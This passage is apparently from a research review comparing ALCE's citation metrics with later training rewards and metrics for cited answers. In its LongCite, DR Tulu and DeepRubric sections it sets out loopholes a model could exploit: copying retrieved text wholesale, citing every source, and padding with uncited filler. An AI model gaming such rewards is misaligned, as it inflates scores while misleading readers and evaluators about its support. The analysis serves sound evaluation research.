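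The same people rated CaLF's ELI5 answers less informative than the simpler model's, at 3.3 out of 5 compared with 4.13, although CaLF scored slightly higher on claim recall, an automatic measure, in the main results. Aly and colleagues attribute this to poor search results. When the passages contained little useful information, CaLF still kept to them, so its answers were well supported but less informative.

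They also repeated Gao and colleagues' test of shortcuts on ASQA, using a variant that copies the retrieved passages without a length limit. The copy scored 50.6 for EM recall and about 98 for citation recall and precision, while CaLF scored 39.9 and about 84. The copy did much worse on MAUVE (11.8 against 80.1) and ROUGE-L (25.3 against 40.5). Huang, Hu and colleagues' training reward includes neither MAUVE nor ROUGE-L, so on its own it would favor wholesale copying. Their limits on length and penalty for drifting from the distilled model prevented this.

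### Methods that used ALCE only as a test

FRONT trained a model without using ALCE's scores. Huang, Feng and colleagues took real Google queries, retrieved passages from the web and had ChatGPT write cited answers. ChatGPT then removed uninformative answers, and a model trained on the human labels from Liu and colleagues' audit removed poorly supported ones. About 8,000 answers remained.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to copy useful quotations from the passages, each with its passage number, before writing an answer based on them. The second used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Both answers in a pair followed the same quotations, but ChatGPT wrote the better one and a small prompted model wrote the worse one.

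The table gives citation F1 for LLaMA-2-7B.

| Training | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers | 65.6 | 41.2 | 21.4 |
| With quotations first | 67.4 | 46.2 | 22.5 |
| With quotations and preference pairs (FRONT) | 73.6 | 56.9 | 24.8 |

The final model of Huang, Hu and colleagues, which has the same base model as FRONT, would have an F1 of about 77 on ASQA, 61 on ELI5 and 20 on QAMPARI. FRONT comes within 4 points of it on two datasets and beats it on the third, though the two models were tested on partly different questions. A model can therefore score well on ALCE without being trained on a reward taken directly from ALCE's definitions.

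FRONT's answers didn't become more correct as its citations improved. On ELI5, its claim recall was 9.2, compared with 9.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 12.5 for ChatGPT. On QAMPARI, its recall-5 was 11.5, compared with 20.3 for ChatGPT. So methods that don't train on the TRUE model's outputs can also improve citations without improving coverage.

The quotations gave readers exact text to check. Annotators found that 94% of the quotations on ASQA came from the passage cited for them, compared with 92% on ELI5 and 86% on QAMPARI.

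APO also trains a model on pairs of answers, but compares them sentence by sentence. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B on 6,330 cited answers from existing datasets. They then generated 95,263 pairs automatically, using Self-RAG's 7B model to identify which passages were relevant and which sentences were supported. To produce the worse sentence in a pair, they told the model to make a specific mistake, such as inventing a fact, mixing up two sources or leaving out a key point.

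Training on pairs of better and worse sentences raised citation F1 from 63.5 to 71.2 on ASQA and from 18.2 to 25.2 on ELI5. Training on only the better sentences gave a higher citation F1 on ELI5, 32.5, but lowered claim recall from 13.0 to 10.6. With the pairs, claim recall was 13.5.

APO also has a step that fits ALCE's rules closely, so the benchmark evidently influenced the system's design even though its scores played no part in training. After the model finishes an answer, a program gives each uncited sentence the citations of the next cited sentence. The added citations can raise recall but not lower it, and they may point readers to a passage that the model did not draw on for that sentence. Li and colleagues report no results without this step, so its contribution to the final score is unknown.

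Self-RAG trains a model to decide when to search and to write special tokens that assess the passages and its own sentences. Its 7B version had an F1 of 67.4 on ASQA but did much worse on ALCE's other kinds of question. Huang, Feng and colleagues measured an F1 of 26.5 on ELI5 and 13.5 on QAMPARI, where its recall-5 was only 2.3.

### Better support and factual accuracy

Two of these studies also used FActScore to check whether the answers became more factual. FActScore estimates the share of an answer's claims that are true, regardless of its citations.

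Huang, Hu and colleagues tested their model on ExpertQA, a set of 2,169 questions that require specialist knowledge and that they had not used to train the model. They measured support with AutoAIS, which is similar to citation recall.

| Model | AutoAIS | FActScore | Sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After distillation | 51.3 | 83.5 | 3.4 |
| After rejection sampling and PPO | 66.1 | 83.8 | 2.9 |
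| ChatGPT, prompted | 57.0 | 85.8 | 3.8 |

The improvement in citation carried over to new subjects, where support rose by almost 15 points. The share of true claims rose by only 0.3 points and stayed below ChatGPT's. The trained model also wrote shorter answers. It may have left out sentences it couldn't support, or it may have declined more questions, since the ExpertQA prompt allowed it to.

Aly and colleagues found a larger gain in accuracy on biographies. Compared with fine-tuning on four examples, CaLF raised citation recall from 69.3 to 92.7 and FActScore from 78.7 to 83.4. They suspected that many of the remaining errors came from passages about the wrong person, so they had both models decline to answer when no passage title matched the name in the question. This rule raised the simpler model's FActScore to 86.1, higher than CaLF's score without the rule, and raised CaLF's to 88.9.

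## Which later metrics and rewards changed ALCE's definitions?

The training methods of 2023 and 2024 mostly kept ALCE's definitions or used them as a test. Other researchers changed the definitions to score citations in long documents, research reports, video or scientific papers. Some cite ALCE as their source, while others arrived at rules that only resemble ALCE's.

### Partial credit from an LLM judge

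*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) took citation recall and precision from ALCE and replaced the TRUE model with GPT-4o. Its benchmark, LongBench-Cite, gives a model a whole document of several thousand words or more instead of a few retrieved passages. The model cites numbered sentences or runs of sentences and marks where each of its own statements begins and ends.

They also changed the scoring rules:

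- **Recall for cited statements:** GPT-4o reads the statement with all of its cited text and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
- **Recall for uncited statements:** GPT-4o decides whether the statement only introduces, connects, summarizes or reasons from other parts of the answer. If so, it scores 1, and otherwise 0.
- **Precision:** A citation scores 1 if it supports at least part of its statement, whatever the other citations contain.

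Under these rules, the sentence that names Franklin, Adams and Jay as signers of the Treaty of Paris but cites a passage that omits Jay has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1, whereas ALCE gives it 0 for both. The new precision rule solves the problem of partial support that Gao and colleagues left open, but it can't identify redundant citations. If a statement cites five sentences that all report the same fact, all five score 1.

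A model could also cite the entire document for every statement. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues report the average length of the cited text alongside citation F1. Length doesn't affect F1, and they acknowledge that long citations gave some models an unfair advantage. On government reports, GLM-4's citations averaged 188 tokens, while those of their own model, LongCite-9B, averaged 86.

To check the new judge, the researchers hand-labeled 1,064 statements and 909 citations from three models' answers to 50 questions. Each table cell gives recall, then precision.

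| Model | People | GPT-4o | ALCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 61.2 / 67.5 | 47.6 / 53.9 | 46.1 / 29.1 |
| LongCite-8B | 79.6 / 88.9 | 62.0 / 79.7 | 59.6 / 39.5 |
| LongCite-9B | 72.8 / 84.2 | 57.6 / 78.1 | 64.2 / 45.1 |

GPT-4o ranked the models in the same order as people did, while ALCE ranked LongCite-9B first. For recall, Cohen's kappa with the human labels was 0.593 for GPT-4o, with partial support counted as no support, and 0.247 for ALCE. For precision, it was 0.655 for GPT-4o and 0.146 for ALCE.

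This comparison favors GPT-4o, because the human annotators labeled the answers by LongCite's rules. They accepted about 80% of citations on average, while about 38% passed ALCE's check, so the two could have agreed on at most about 58%. Some of the questions were in Chinese, and the TRUE model's training sets are in English. The low kappa therefore shows that ALCE is a poor substitute for LongCite's metric on these documents. It does not show that the TRUE model is bad at detecting entailment in the short English passages it was chosen for.

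GPT-4o was stricter than people here, although LLM judges have been too lenient in other studies. Zhang and colleagues attribute the strictness to unclear words in the cited sentences, such as "he" or "our method". A sentence cut from a long document lacks the title that identifies the subject of an ALCE passage.

### A citation reward for research reports

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model of the same name, which has 8 billion parameters, searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Most of the feedback came from rubrics, which list criteria for a good answer to a particular question, but they added a separate reward for citations. They name no source where they define this reward, which resembles LongCite's version of the scores more closely than ALCE's.

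The first step is to extract a set of claims $\mathcal{C}$ from the report. For each claim $c$, a program joins the text of all the cited sources, and an LLM judge (GPT-4.1-mini) supplies two numbers:

- The recall $r(c)$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. If the claim has no citation, $r(c)$ is 0 if the judge thinks it needs one and 1 if not.
- The precision $p(c)$ is 1 if the joined text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. An uncited claim gets 1.

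The score for a claim is the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if both are 0:

$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c) + p(c)}$$

The citation reward combines the average of $f(c)$ over all claims, $\overline{F_1}$, with a format term:

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

Here $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of the report's distinct cited sources that the model retrieved. It is 0 if the report has no citations.

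ALCE gives the claim about the three signers 0 for both recall and precision. A DR Tulu judge that recognized partial support would give $r = 0.5$ and $p = 1$, so

$$f = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The next table applies both rules to the four-sentence answer about American independence, treating each sentence as one claim.

| Claim | Cited passages | ALCE recall | $r$ | $p$ | $f$ |
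|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The vote and the treaty | 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The three signers | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "I hope this answers your question." | None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | | | 0.92 |

Both cited passages exist, so the format term is 1 and the reward is $0.6 \times 0.92 + 0.4 = 0.95$. Under ALCE's definitions, the same answer has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.75, so its citation F1 is 0.6.

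The precision term has almost no effect on the score in this formula. If the joined text supports a claim even partly, it must also be relevant, so $p = 1$. If it gives no support, $r = 0$ and $f = 0$ whatever the value of $p$. Unless the judge's ratings are inconsistent, recall alone therefore determines a claim's score, which can only be 0, 2/3 or 1.

DR Tulu's reward therefore doesn't penalize unnecessary citations. If the claim about the vote cited passage 1 and a passage about student loans, ALCE would give the two citations a precision of 1/2. DR Tulu's reward would give the claim full marks, because the combined text supports it. The model could cite every retrieved source for every claim without lowering its citation reward, as long as the longer text didn't cause the judge to make errors.

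The rule for uncited claims also lets padding raise the score. Suppose a report makes four claims that need support and has good citations for two, so $\overline{F_1}$ is 2/4. Adding four sentences that only introduce or connect ideas would raise $\overline{F_1}$ to 6/8, whereas under ALCE it would lower recall from 2/4 to 2/8.

Invented sources fare worse than they do in ALCE's code. Suppose a report has two claims that need support, and one of them cites a real source that proves it. The reward depends on the other claim as follows, assuming that the judge finds no support in an invented source:

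| Citation for the other claim | $\overline{F_1}$ | $R_{\text{fmt}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real source that doesn't support it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A source that doesn't exist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rubrics may prevent some of the abuse that the citation reward allows. During training, an LLM compares the model's latest reports and writes new criteria, including negative ones that penalize undesirable behavior. Shao and colleagues give the example of a negative criterion that can penalize a model for copying retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision. ALCE relies on MAUVE and correctness to detect such copying.

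Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's score from 72.3 to 88.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark of research reports that Hwang and colleagues studied. The benchmark includes citation recall and precision, but the gain came from all the rewards together, so it doesn't show how much the citation reward contributed.

### DeepRubric's changes to the reward

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapted DR Tulu's citation reward for another 8-billion-parameter research model. It kept the scores for each claim and the weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Its judge is an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The citation reward makes up 0.2 of the total reward, and the rubrics make up 0.5.

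Their main change is to the format term:

$$R_{\text{fmt}} = v\,m\,(0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\,n)$$

- $v$ is the share of cited sources that exist, as in DR Tulu.
- $m$ is the share of cited claims that are long enough to mean something, with at least four words or similar units and 18 characters.
- $d$ measures how widely and evenly the citations spread through the report.
- $n$ is the number of distinct valid sources divided by six, up to a maximum of 1.

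The length requirement presumably stops the model from earning credit for citations attached to stray words. The other two additions reward the appearance of a well-sourced report. If $v$ and $m$ are both 1 and the spread stays the same, adding three surplus sources to a report that has three raises the citation reward by $0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.04$. Finding full support for one previously unsupported claim in a report of 20 claims raises it by only $0.6 \times 1/20 = 0.03$.

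The judge's instructions are also looser than ALCE's standard. They allow a full-support rating when the source supports "most information" in the statement, so the claim about the three signers might get full marks. They describe the statement and source in such cases as "almost identical", which could favor close copying.

### Claims smaller than a sentence

ALCE treats a sentence such as "Cups can be made of glass [1] and plastic [2][3]" as a single statement. *ALiiCE* (2024), by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, keeps the TRUE model and ALCE's precision rule but applies them to each separate claim within a sentence.

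A program finds these claims with a dependency tree, a diagram of which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others:

1. It removes the citation marks and builds the tree.
2. It links each group of marks to the nearest word, preferring the word before it. Here the words are "glass" and "plastic".
3. It finds the lowest point in the tree that connects the two words.
4. For each group, it removes or replaces the branch that belongs to the other group and turns the remaining tree back into text.

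The resulting claims are "Cups can be made of glass", which is checked against passage 1, and "Cups can be made of plastic", which is checked against passages 2 and 3.

This division catches misplaced citations. If the system had cited the passage about plastic after "glass" and the one about glass after "plastic", the sentence would still have a recall of 1 under ALCE, because the pooled passages support it, but both of the smaller claims would score 0 under ALiiCE.

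ALiiCE also removes some of the unfair penalties in ALCE's precision. The sentence that cites one vote passage and two treaty passages has a precision of 1/3 under ALCE. If each citation comes directly after the claim it supports, ALiiCE counts all three as precise, because each treaty passage fully supports the smaller claim on its own.

On ASQA answers that have citations in more than one place in a sentence, the two metrics differ as expected from these effects. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

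| Model with five passages | ALiiCE | ALCE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.4 / 74.2 | 80.4 / 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 69.3 / 75.7 | 76.0 / 66.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 56.9 / 64.3 | 60.3 / 57.9 |

Three annotators judged answers of this kind. On ASQA, their average kappa with ALiiCE was 0.71 for recall and 0.62 for precision. Gao and colleagues had found 0.698 and 0.525 for ALCE. The higher agreement on precision is encouraging, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the answers and annotators were different.

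The grammar program's errors had little effect on the TRUE model's output. One error left a stray word in a claim about signs of fetal death, producing "gas Deuel's halo sign". When the team had GPT-3.5 correct the claims, the model's output stayed the same for 1,930 of 1,935 claims on ASQA and 3,891 of 3,923 on ELI5.

The larger limitation is that models seldom place citations this way. Only 8% of GPT-3.5's ELI5 answers did so in one setup. When all the citations come at the end of a sentence, the program has no separate positions to use and must check the whole sentence, as ALCE does. The annotators also found that a citation could score well without helping the reader, an objection that Xu and colleagues later made to ALCE.

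### Video and audio as sources

In *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) extended citation scores to articles written from video, audio and images as well as text. They identify two obstacles to using ALCE directly: a sentence often contains several claims, and current models can't take in several long videos joined together.

Their framework, MiRAGE, uses an LLM to split each sentence into subclaims that make sense on their own. It has two citation scores, whose names are easy to confuse with ALCE's. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of support that a judge finds. The first score, CiteP, is

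$$\text{CiteP} = \frac{1}{|C_P|} \sum_{c \in C_P} \sigma(c, D_c)$$

where $C_P$ is the set of subclaims in the article and $D_c$ the sources that the subclaim's sentence cites. Martin and colleagues call this precision, but it is close to ALCE's citation recall, with a smaller unit. It has no test for surplus citations.

The second score, CiteR, starts from a set of reference subclaims $C_R$ that a good article should contain:

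$$\text{CiteR} = \frac{1}{|C_R|} \sum_{c \in C_R} \max_{d \in G_c} \max_{s \in S_d} \sigma(c, s)$$

Here $G_c$ is the set of sources that establish the subclaim $c$, and $S_d$ is the set of sentences in the article that cite source $d$. Suppose the reference includes the fact that a storm closed an airport, and two videos show this. An article gets credit for the fact only if it reports the closure in a sentence that cites one of those videos. CiteR therefore measures both coverage of the reference, which ALCE measures as correctness, and whether the article cites sources that establish the facts it covers.

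Martin and colleagues tested the scores by comparing them with human judgments of articles that three versions of one system had written about ten topics, using videos as sources. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, here on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Score | Agreement on support from the videos | Agreement on overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| CiteP, checked against the videos | 26.7 | −10.4 |
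| CiteR | −6.7 | 42.9 |
| ALCE's citation quality, adapted for video | −8.5 | −0.6 |

These figures are rough because they cover so few systems and topics. They suggest that CiteP captures support a little better than the adapted ALCE score does, and that people's ratings of an article depend on something else. The judge is part of the problem, since the most accurate model tested got about 80% of claims right when it used the picture alone, and the best result for picture and sound together was 70%.

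According to the abstract, MiRAGE also outperforms ALCE on text, but the main comparison on text doesn't include ALCE. In that comparison, CiteP agrees with people better than ARGUE, another citation metric, does (79.2 against 66.3).

### The model's own probabilities as a reward

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) measures how much the cited text affects the model that wrote the statement, rather than using an entailment model. It cites ALCE only as an example of work that cites short paragraphs, but its two tests resemble ALCE's use of joint support and removal.

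Let $C$ be the full document, $E$ all the sentences cited for a statement $r$, and $p(r \mid C)$ the probability that the model would write $r$ after reading $C$. The first test removes the cited text and measures the drop in probability. The second keeps only the cited text and measures how well the probability holds:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$
$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

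Their sum is the reward. The probability with the full document cancels out:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

For example, suppose the model has a probability of 0.4 of writing a statement from the cited text alone and 0.05 from the rest of the document. The reward is $\ln(0.4/0.05) \approx 2.1$. If another sentence in the document states the same fact, the probability without the cited text might be 0.45, and the reward would fall to about −0.1. Citing both sentences would restore the reward. SelfCite thus encourages a model to cite every copy of a fact, while ALCE accepts any one of them.

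The reward also comes closer than ALCE to measuring whether the source had a causal effect on the statement, which is Wallat and colleagues' third condition for a faithful citation. If training alone already makes the model likely to state that Berlin is the capital of Germany, removing the cited text may hardly change the probability of that statement. The reward would then be low even though the cited text proves the statement.

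SelfCite removes all the cited sentences at once, so it doesn't measure how much each one matters. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a good citation changes neither probability much. To limit such additions, Chuang and colleagues reject most candidate citations longer than 384 tokens. They found that the best-scoring citations still tended to be slightly longer than the originals. When they trained a model to prefer the better citations, they added random nearby sentences to the worse ones so that the model couldn't succeed merely by citing more.

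The reward was used to choose the best of ten lists of citations sampled from LongCite-8B for each statement. It was also used to train the model on pairs of better and worse citations, using 2,000 documents with questions. Both methods were tested on LongBench-Cite, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Version of LongCite-8B | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten | 77.5 | 93.4 |
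| Trained | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Trained, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |

The reward didn't use GPT-4o, so the model couldn't have gained by learning GPT-4o's mistakes directly. Longer citations may explain some of the improvement, but the version with the highest F1 cites less text than the version that was only trained.

### Rewards for finding a known source

If researchers already know the right source, they can compare it with the model's choice instead of judging entailment. Two papers from 2026 do this, and neither bases its reward on ALCE's definitions.

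*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides a citation in a scientific paper and has a model search for the cited work. The reward is 1 if the model selects that work and 0 otherwise. Training on 350 passages raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from later papers.

This reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it measures whether the model cites the same paper as the passage's author. A model therefore scores 0 for citing a different paper that supports the passage equally well, and 1 for repeating an author's poor choice. Choi and colleagues treat finding the source as a first stage, and leave checking for support and handling other valid citations to later stages.

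In Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCite-RL*, the source is a page image, and the citation is a box around the part that contains the answer. The model retrieves a page, crops it one or more times and then draws the final box. Let $c^*$ be the correct region, $c_T$ the last crop and $c$ the final box. The two citation rewards are

$$R_{\text{process}} = \frac{|c_T \cap c^*|}{|c^*|} \qquad R_{\text{outcome}} = \frac{|c \cap c^*|}{|c \cup c^*|}$$

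where the bars denote area. The first is the share of the correct region that the crop preserves. The second also penalizes excess. A box that contains the whole correct region but is twice as large would score 1 by the first formula and 1/2 by the second. ALCE's precision penalizes an unnecessary passage in a similar way, but it has no penalty for unnecessary text within a passage.

The full reward adds separate terms for retrieving the right image and giving the right answer, so a model that marks the correct region but misreads it still gets credit for the citation. Zhao and colleagues report better citations and more accurate answers after training. However, the method depends on region labels, which rarely exist for open-ended answers that could draw on many sources.

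### Which parts of ALCE's design survived

The table compares the works that judge citations by their effect on a statement rather than by a known answer.

| Work | Link to ALCE | Cited texts judged together | Separate check on each citation | Verdict on support | Uncited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Cites it as the source | Yes | Yes, for partial support | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Loses marks only if it needs a citation |
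| Shao and colleagues | Resembles it | Yes | No | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Loses marks only if it needs a citation |
| Zhu and colleagues | Indirect, through DR Tulu | Yes | No | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Loses marks only if it needs a citation |
| *ALiiCE* | Cites it as the source | Yes | Yes, by leaving one out | 0 or 1 | Not covered by the definition |
| Martin and colleagues | Cites it and adapts it for comparison | In the formula, but not in practice for video | No | Strength of support | Stays in the average |
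| Chuang and colleagues | Cites it in passing | Yes | No | Change in log probability | No separate rule |

Later metrics and rewards most often kept ALCE's test of joint support, which checks whether a sentence's citations together support it. LongCite and ALiiCE also kept the separate check on each citation, but only ALiiCE kept ALCE's binary verdicts and its method of leaving out one citation at a time. Unlike ALCE, LongCite, DR Tulu and DeepRubric do not penalize every uncited sentence.

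DR Tulu and DeepRubric also dropped ALCE's penalty for surplus citations, so an answer can score high on either and still give readers unnecessary sources to check.
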